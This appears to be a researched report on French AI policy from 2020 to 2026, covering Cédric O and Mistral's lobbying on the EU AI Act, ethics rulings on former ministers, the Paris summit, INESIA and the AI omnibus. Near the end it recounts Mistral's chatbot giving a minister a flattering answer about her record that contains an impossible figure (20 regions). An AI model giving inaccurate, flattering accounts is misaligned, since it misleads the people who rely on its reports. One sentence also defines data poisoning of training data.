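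O told the inquiry that the threshold was no problem for Mistral, which had raised a lot of money, but was a problem for small companies. In November 2023 he had argued that the Act could kill Mistral. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations takes about seven million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, a single successful run costs about $14 million, before salaries and failed experiments. Few companies with a handful of employees spend that much. O's forecast that powerful models will become easier to train is a better argument, because a fixed threshold would then catch smaller firms unless the Commission raised it.

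Start-ups like his are mostly outside this part of the law. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that adapts someone else's model generally takes on a model provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

O also told the inquiry that, above a certain level of training compute, "you have to request an authorisation". Articles 51 to 55 of the Act contain no such requirement. Article 51 sets the threshold, Articles 53 and 55 set out providers' duties, and Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The closest provision is Article 52, which requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can release its model without the Commission's approval, although the Commission can later restrict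 or withdraw the model. When Chatelain asked which articles caused trouble, O could not remember.

### Whether his views changed

Chatelain suggested to O that his position had changed between the ministry and Mistral. He answered that it had not changed "d'un iota" (one iota) and offered to send her quotations. He told her he had always said that Europe's attitude to innovation was an enormous problem.

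Some evidence supports this. France signed the cautious fourteen-country paper of October 2020 while O was digital minister. His 2022 call for "more regulation" is compatible with wanting strict rules for platforms and risky uses of AI but none for models.

The French presidency's draft of May 2022 is harder to reconcile with O's claim, because it put duties on model developers of the kind he later opposed. France was drafting as a broker, but no public objection by O from that time is known. His general attitude to innovation may well have stayed the same, but his campaign against these duties is documented only from 2023, after he had acquired a stake in a model developer.

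His account of the dates is weaker. He told the inquiry that the provisions he objected to had appeared in September 2023, and that an open letter on AI's dangers signed by Elon Musk had prompted the Commission to regulate large models urgently. That letter dates from March 2023. The Council had already agreed in December 2022 to extend some duties to general-purpose AI, and the Parliament voted for duties on all foundation models in June 2023. O attacked the Parliament's text in his own open letter that month. He is roughly right only about the second tier for the most capable models, which negotiators did not seriously discuss until the autumn.

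He now wants the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems to apply sooner than the EU does. He regretted that the AI omnibus would postpone them, especially where children are concerned, and said that some should be stricter, including in his own sector. He said the rules were not good for his business, but that it was normal for them to apply to anyone who puts AI tools in children's hands. This position goes against his own commercial interest, though perhaps less than it seems to, because the Act's list for education covers such things as admissions, marking and exam monitoring, and may not include a companion that parents buy for use at home.

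### What the HATVP allowed

For three years after leaving office, a former minister needs the HATVP's opinion before taking paid work in a company. The HATVP first considers the risk of a criminal offence. Article 432-13 of the penal code forbids former ministers to work for, advise or invest in a company that they supervised, made contracts with or proposed decisions about in the previous three years. The penalty is up to three years in prison and a €200,000 fine. The HATVP then asks whether the new job could compromise the independence of the administration.

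O's consulting business passed this review with conditions. Under HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), he had to refrain from:

- working for or investing in any company about which he had taken such decisions as a minister, or in one closely tied to it;
- selling services to his former ministries, until July 2023 for public accounts and until 20 May 2025 for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs;
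- approaching those ministries for himself or for clients, until the same dates;
- approaching ministers who had served with him, or former staff still in public posts, for three years after they had stopped working together.

The HATVP also "suggested" that O consult it before taking a client or a stake in the digital sector. Its opinion contains no general ban on owning shares in technology companies, although Corporate Europe Observatory writes that O was not allowed to own them.

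The HATVP refused only one of the six projects on which its opinions are known. In the autumn of 2022, O wanted to join the board of Atos, a French IT group that had received state subsidies in 2021 for quantum computing, 5G and cloud projects. His office had advised on these subsidies, and his staff had represented the economy ministry at the meetings about them. In its *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022), the HATVP found a substantial risk of the criminal offence and declared the post incompatible with his former duties.

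The HATVP allowed the other four projects, each time with limits on lobbying his former colleagues and departments. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-243 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) concerns the strategic council of a private digital school in Marseille, and HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) concerns the board of Artefact, a data consultancy. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024) concerns a seat on the board of the digital marketing group Solocal. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) concerns his education company, of which he was to own 49.5 per cent. In that decision, the HATVP also barred him from taking on clients about which he had made decisions in office, and found no risk of foreign influence.

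None of the six opinions names Mistral. The HATVP does not publish all its opinions, so it may have examined the investment without making the result public. Article 432-13, as worded, posed little legal risk to O, because Mistral did not exist while he was a minister and he could not have supervised or subsidised it. The article deals with favours to existing companies and does not cover a former minister who invests in a new company and then campaigns on a law he had followed in office.

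The lobbying conditions are more relevant, but they had large gaps. They did not cover the EU institutions, where O was free to argue Mistral's case, or mention the president, who is not a member of the government under the French constitution. They did cover Le Maire, who had served with O, and the economy ministry, where Barrot worked. Borne had also served with O, but it is debatable whether sitting on a committee at her invitation counts as approaching her.

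In June 2024 the HATVP confirmed to Electron Libre that it had opened a file on O, but no outcome is publicly known. The opinions of July and September 2024 found no reason to doubt that he had avoided conflicts of interest while in office, which is a separate question from whether he respected the lobbying limits afterwards.

Latombe raised the case again in February 2026, without naming O, when the HATVP's president, Jean Maïa, was seeking a new term. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), Maïa replied that the case raised the question of whether the HATVP could enforce its own conditions. A new plan of checks was meant to improve enforcement. He made no finding about O and said it was not for him to judge whether the law was too permissive.

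### The accusation in the Senate

The dispute reached parliament on 20 December 2023, less than two weeks after the deal on the AI Act. That March, the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly had co-written a report on the draft Act for the Senate's European affairs committee (Gattolin, Morin-Desailly and colleagues, *Rapport d'information*, 2023). She now told the government, "We know that Cédric O and Mistral influenced the French government's position". PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government's Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023) reports that she also denounced O's "spectacular enrichment" and the weight of American companies and funds among Mistral's investors.

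Barrot replied that it was the HATVP's job to ensure that former ministers had no conflicts of interest. He denied that France had become a spokesperson for private interests and said the government had listened to everyone and followed only the general interest. His first point was weak if the HATVP had not examined the Mistral investment, and PYMNTS does not report him saying whether it had.

The €23 million that O's shares "reportedly earned him", according to Corporate Europe Observatory, was probably a gain on paper, as there is no evidence that he sold any of them. The accusation came ten days after Mistral announced a large funding round, which brought the total it had raised in 2023 to almost €500 million, according to École Polytechnique's *Mistral AI, the French AI nugget co-founded by two X alumni* (2023). The round valued the company at about €2 billion, so a €23 million stake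 would have been a little over 1 per cent. The €23 million figure is now long out of date, since Mistral's law firm, Orrick (2026), puts the company's value at more than €21 billion after its latest round in September 2026. The current value of O's stake depends on how many shares he has kept and how far new ones have diluted them.

### How much influence Mistral had

Corporate Europe Observatory claims that lobbying by Mistral and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha, "tipped the scales", and that O played an outsized role in the French position. It has good evidence that Mistral had access to policymakers. Mistral met the head of the Commission's digital department about two months after its founding, when it was still tiny. Mistral and another start-up, Dust, also had dinner with Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and Macron had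 made an announcement based on it the next.

This does not prove decisive influence. Polu did not work for Mistral, and his remark as quoted does not mention the AI Act. France had been wary of strict AI rules since 2020, before Mistral existed, and the government had its own reasons to protect a national champion. Mistral may have given the government technical arguments and a concrete company to defend. Distinguishing Mistral's influence from what ministers already wanted would require records of their meetings with O, which are not public.

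Either side can cite the result of the negotiations, because the final Act is much lighter for most developers than the Parliament's text of June 2023 but much stricter than the French, German and Italian paper of November. Mensch told Le Monde afterwards that the final version was "perfectly manageable for us", though he still objected to any duty to disclose business secrets.

Mistral's partnership with Microsoft, announced in February 2024, revived the suspicion. Microsoft invested €15 million, and Mistral was to train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. The timing was awkward because the government had defended Mistral as a European alternative to American companies. Bertuzzi asked whether the two companies were already preparing the deal during the AI Act talks. He reported that many participants had noticed the big American companies lobbying less towards the end of the talks,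 when Mistral was arguing against strict rules.

Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft, and the Commission said it would look at the partnership under competition law. Microsoft's investment was about 3 per cent of what Mistral had raised by then, too little to give it control. Access to Microsoft's customers was probably worth more to Mistral than the money. It is still unknown whether the two companies began talks before the political deal on the AI Act in December 2023.

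## Chappaz, Le Hénanff and the turn to investment and sovereignty, 2024–2026

Clara Chappaz, who had run the government's start-up agency, La French Tech, was the first digital minister with artificial intelligence in her title. Philippe Latombe, the deputy who complained that digital affairs ranked last in the government, also disliked the new title. He argued in October 2024 that AI is only one part of digital technology, and that singling it out implied the government would favour it over everything else. This worried him at a time when cybersecurity and digital sovereignty, the aim of depending less on foreign suppliers and foreign law, were so pressing. The government replied that AI was a strategic lever for sovereignty, so it did not accept that AI and sovereignty competed.

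One of Chappaz's first acts was to present a bill to bring an EU cybersecurity directive into French law. The Senate passed it in March 2025, but in January 2026 her successor still could not tell deputies when the National Assembly would debate it.

### The Paris summit

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The earlier meetings at Bletchley and Seoul had focused mainly on safety, and the new name reflected a wider agenda. Macron's special envoy, Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired the AI Commission, led the preparations. Chappaz travelled abroad beforehand to talk to governments, researchers and companies. On 18 March she defended the summit's results before parliament's foreign affairs committee, calling it an "immense succès" and a moment of collective pride, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Clara Chappaz* (2025).

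About sixty countries signed the final declaration, which called for open, inclusive and ethical AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Chappaz also listed Current AI, a foundation to fund open AI tools with an initial €400 million from governments and companies, and a coalition with the UN and the EU to reduce AI's environmental footprint.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" on the day it closed, saying it had paid too little attention to the security risks of fast-improving systems. The British government declined to sign the declaration for a similar reason, saying it was too vague about global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. It is hard to see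 what wording would have satisfied both governments, since Britain wanted more about danger in the text and the United States wanted less. Chappaz described the summit as a first step and hoped to win the British over later.

Her verdict is fair if the Paris summit's aim was to gather many countries and attract money. It achieved less on the subjects of the two earlier summits. Leading AI companies had promised in Seoul to publish their plans for handling severe risks by the Paris summit, but Chappaz did not mention those promises when she presented the results to the committee.

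### The €109 billion

Macron's biggest announcement at the summit was €109 billion of private investment in French AI infrastructure, mostly data centres. Chappaz said an Emirati project accounted for €50 billion of this. The Canadian investor Brookfield and the British company Fluidstack had other projects, and she expected 3 to 4 gigawatts of capacity in total. By comparison, the state had committed about €2.5 billion to its AI strategy since 2018.

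Christelle D'Intorni, a right-wing deputy, thought the French effort was small compared with Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre plan of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Chappaz replied that the two were of the same order relative to each country's size. Her claim holds per person, since €109 billion is about €1,600 for each person in France and $500 billion is about $1,500 for each American. However, she was comparing all the projects announced in France with a single American one.

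The left-wing deputy Arnaud Le Gall asked who would control the data centres. He noted that the Emirati fund was also a partner in Stargate and asked what would keep the two projects separate. Chappaz answered that France should look beyond who the investors were, because there are no models without computing power. That is a good reason to want data centres in France, but it does not settle who would control them. She also called Mistral's partnership with Microsoft good news, because French models need distributors.

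### INESIA

Just before the summit, the government created INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. It coordinates existing bodies, such as Inria, and has no laboratory of its own. Chappaz said the government chose this form to avoid the cost of another organisation. The member bodies test the security and transparency of models, check whether they comply with the AI Act and help others who evaluate AI products. INESIA also represents France among the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since Bletchley.

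D'Intorni asked what resources INESIA would have, and whether it would be "a small observatory" without any weight against the great powers. Chappaz explained how it would work but gave no budget or staff numbers. Pooling specialists makes sense, since Inria and the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, already employ them, but they have other duties. Testing the most capable models before release also requires cooperation from mostly American companies, and Chappaz did not say how INESIA would get it.

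### Chappaz on the AI Act and on risk

Chappaz told the committee that France had always argued for regulating the uses of AI, and that the Act did just that. The first claim is not quite right given the French presidency's draft of May 2022, nor is the second given the Act's chapter on models.

Chappaz described the AI Act as a tool for competitiveness and promised that France would apply it in a balanced way that was "favorable à l'innovation" (favorable to innovation). A minister has some influence over how the Act is applied because national authorities supervise most high-risk systems, though the Commission supervises general-purpose models. Her view on postponing the Act is not known. She left office in October 2025, a month before the Commission proposed a delay.

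The dangers she talked about most were disinformation and cyberattacks. She recalled a fake video from March 2022 in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell the country to lay down its arms. She said that AI makes such deception possible on a larger scale, but that hostile groups do not necessarily need it. She also mentioned data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or harmful examples in a model's training data. In November 2024 she had launched a call for projects on cybersecurity tools, partly to deal with such attacks. Her remedies were detection tools, the EU's platform rules and Viginum, the French service that tracks foreign manipulation online.

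### Le Hénanff's programme

Anne Le Hénanff, a deputy from the centre-right party Horizons, became minister on 12 October 2025. She and Chappaz had already both contributed to *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a special issue of the Horizons magazine, along with Édouard Philippe and Philippe Aghion.

Le Hénanff presented her programme to the economic affairs committee on 13 January 2026, in a hearing published as the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Anne Le Hénanff* (2026). Its four aims were for France to control its digital foundations (networks, data centres and cloud services), help European companies become world-class, make the digital space more secure, and earn users' trust. She treated the foundations as infrastructure like energy or transport, and warned that a nation that does not control them risks becoming dependent on others, perhaps irreversibly. She said control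 meant choosing suppliers, checking them and keeping the upper hand, rather than making everything at home.

She reported that nine of the twelve main data-centre projects in the €109 billion of planned investment had secured their sites. This is progress, but the figure does not show how many data centres have been built or how much of the money is committed.

The Socialist Karim Benbrahim said that France's industrial lag had grown in the eight years since the Villani report, and that he had heard nothing in Le Hénanff's speech that would change this. She conceded that France was behind in cloud computing but thought it was very well placed in AI and quantum technology.

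### A European preference

Her main proposal for reducing dependence was a European preference in public purchasing, which would let public bodies favour European suppliers of digital services. The economic case is that public purchasing amounts to about 15 per cent of the EU's GDP, and a start-up needs customers more than subsidies. The state also has a security interest in using suppliers that a foreign government cannot compel to hand over data.

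Defining a European service is difficult. France and Germany began work on this at a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, with the revision of the EU's procurement directives in mind. In May 2026 Le Hénanff told the inquiry into digital dependence that possible criteria included where the company has its head office, where it stores the data and where the staff running the service are based. She wanted the preference to cover AI, cloud computing, quantum technology and cybersecurity, as the Assemblée nationale's *Audition commune, ouverte à la presse, de M. David Amiel* (2026) records.

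The wording of the criteria matters for S3NS, a French cloud company that is 95 per cent owned by the defence group Thales but sells a service built on Google's technology. ANSSI has given it SecNumCloud, the top French security label. Le Hénanff saw no cause for concern about either security or sovereignty, while Aurélien Lopez-Liguori of the far-right Rassemblement national considered S3NS a sign that France was becoming an American "digital colony". S3NS would probably meet all three of Le Hénanff's criteria, but a rule about who wrote the software would exclude it, along with much of what French administrations now use.

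At the same hearing, David Amiel, the minister for public accounts, told the inquiry that the state spent €4.2 billion on digital goods and services in 2025, not counting its agencies. About 90 per cent of its spending on office software went to suppliers outside Europe, above all Microsoft, but 62 per cent of public cloud purchases went to offers that the government counts as sovereign. In a February 2026 circular, the Prime Minister told ministries to share existing tools first, then to buy, with a preference for sovereign products, and to build their own only as a last resort. Amiel said his main worry was that officials would ignore the approved tools and secretly go on using foreign chatbots because those work well.

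### The AI omnibus

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. They depend heavily on harmonised standards, technical documents that turn a duty such as "ensure human oversight" into things a company can build and test. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the law. The standards were late, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, which postpones the rules.

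| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in hiring or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Safety components of products that other EU laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the European Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Parlement européen's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) lists several changes besides the delay. A function that only assists the user no longer makes a product high-risk if its failure would endanger nobody. Some smaller companies get lighter duties, and the Commission's AI Office gains powers over systems built on general-purpose models. The omnibus also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material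 or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and it requires providers to build in adequate safeguards against both.

Le Hénanff told the inquiry on 20 May that she was delighted with the deal and that French and European companies had been waiting for the delay. Cédric O had told the same inquiry a week earlier that he regretted it.

Two French senators were more critical. Catherine Morin-Desailly, who had accused O and Mistral of influencing the government in 2023, examined the proposal with Karine Daniel for the Senate's European affairs committee. In *L'omnibus numérique européen*, Morin-Desailly and Daniel (2026) accepted that the rules had to be postponed to fixed dates because companies could not prepare without standards. But they called the delay a relative failure of European decision-making and objected to rushed negotiations under pressure from the big platforms'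 lobbyists.

Their strongest disagreement was over sensitive data. To check whether a hiring tool discriminates by ethnic origin, a developer needs to know the origin of the people the tool has assessed, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The omnibus allows its use where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, even for systems that are not high-risk. The senators feared that data on origin, religion or health would then be used for other purposes and itself lead to discrimination. Both concerns are reasonable, and much will depend on how strictly the authorities interpret "strictly necessary". The senators also regretted that the text set no targets for reducing AI's energy and water use and did nothing for copyright holders.

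They did welcome the ban on sexual images, which the Council had added partly at France's initiative. They wrote that the companion ban on child abuse material had been dropped in the final talks, but the text Parliament adopted in June contains both bans. France therefore helped make the Act stricter on sexual images while supporting a delay to the rules for hiring tools and exam software.

### The dangers Le Hénanff names

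That winter, users of the social network X caused a scandal by asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. Le Hénanff told deputies in January that this was "inadmissible" and that the government immediately went to court over such incidents. French law punishes sexual deepfakes with up to three years in prison and a fine of €75,000.

Her thinking about risk centres on children. In January the government was preparing a bill to bar under-fifteens from social networks, and she had been looking for allies in Spain, Denmark, Ireland and elsewhere. She argued in May that the networks' business model, which depends on holding people's attention, harms the development of children and adolescents. Her second campaign was against the manipulation of information, especially at elections. She said that more than half of under-25s get their news mainly from social networks, video platforms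 or AI tools, and that foreign digital interference targets France more than any other EU country. She also spoke at length about cyberattacks, after a series of data thefts from French public bodies. In May the government promised €200 million for cybersecurity from its existing France 2030 investment plan.

These harms come from how people use technology or how platforms are designed. Le Hénanff has made no known statement about humans losing control of AI or using it to make biological or chemical weapons. Her hearings were about the economy and dependence on foreign suppliers, so she had little occasion to raise these subjects. Still, the Act she is responsible for applying lists both risks among its reasons for regulating the most capable models.

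Before the AI summit in India in February 2026, Le Hénanff said that digital regulation can be fully effective only at international level, because companies will otherwise get round it. She wanted the summit to produce concrete results for a responsible technology that serves people. There is no record of what she argued in India itself.

On 29 May Le Hénanff chaired a meeting of the G7's digital ministers in Paris. A few days later Isabelle Rauch, a deputy from her party, said in parliament that France had put AI safety on the agenda. In her reply, published in the Assemblée nationale's *G7 numérique*, Le Hénanff singled out three achievements: a common view of open-source software, tools for companies to assess their progress in adopting AI, and shared principles for protecting minors online. She said the list was not exhaustive, but safety was not among the results she considered strategic.

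### The Anthropic withdrawal and the money

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. For the French government, the episode illustrated almost exactly the dependence it had been warning about.

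Three days after the withdrawal, in an interview reported in RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026), Le Hénanff said that AI was "not the Wild West" because Europe had put a framework in place to control it. She also expected the suspension to help Europe reduce its technological dependencies. The framework has little to do with this problem, because the AI Act sets conditions for companies that offer models in Europe but cannot make a foreign government let them do so. Her second point is stronger, since customers who have lost a supplier overnight have a reason to look for another. But European suppliers are exposed too, because they train their models largely on American chips, which the same export controls can block. Le Hénanff had told Rauch that a data centre consists of layers and that France should be autonomous in as many of them as possible, and in the same answer she counted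 on foreign investors to help achieve this.

The day after her interview, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced another €655 million for AI and a chatbot for a million public employees, according to franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026). Amiel set out the plan for the civil service in an interview with Imperatrice, *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (2026). He had told the inquiry in May that such a plan was weeks away, and 10,000 officials were already testing an assistant based on Mistral's models, so the announcement may not have been the response to Washington that it appeared to be.

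The source of the €655 million is unclear. The budget bill for 2027, presented on 1 October, has no article on AI, and Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, could not clearly find the sum in it. The money may be spread over several ministries or, like the cybersecurity funding, come from France 2030, in which case less of it would be new than the announcement implied.

Le Hénanff and Amiel also signed a pact with the French software and cybersecurity industry on 10 September. *Pacte Numérique et IA*, on numerique.gouv.fr, presents it as a commitment to closer dialogue, so that the state adopts sovereign products faster.

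In October Le Hénanff asked Mistral's chatbot what had been achieved for France and publicised the answer. It credited her with 600 volunteer "AI ambassadors" in 20 regions and 35,000 companies reached by awareness campaigns. France has only 18 regions, so the answer should have been checked. The figures also measure activity and do not show whether any company works better as a result. Messéant (2026), in *Mais à quoi donc sert un ministre chargé de l'IA*, used the episode to ask what such a minister is for.

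On 4 November Le Hénanff defended a French "third way" in AI before the Senate's economic affairs committee, one that would be sustainable, inclusive, sovereign and independent of American or Chinese models. Public Sénat's *Sécurité, emploi* (2026) reports that she again asked for a European preference backed by public purchasing and answered senators' worries about cyberattacks, the environmental impact of data centres and regions that might be left behind. There was no sign of a successor by early December 2026.
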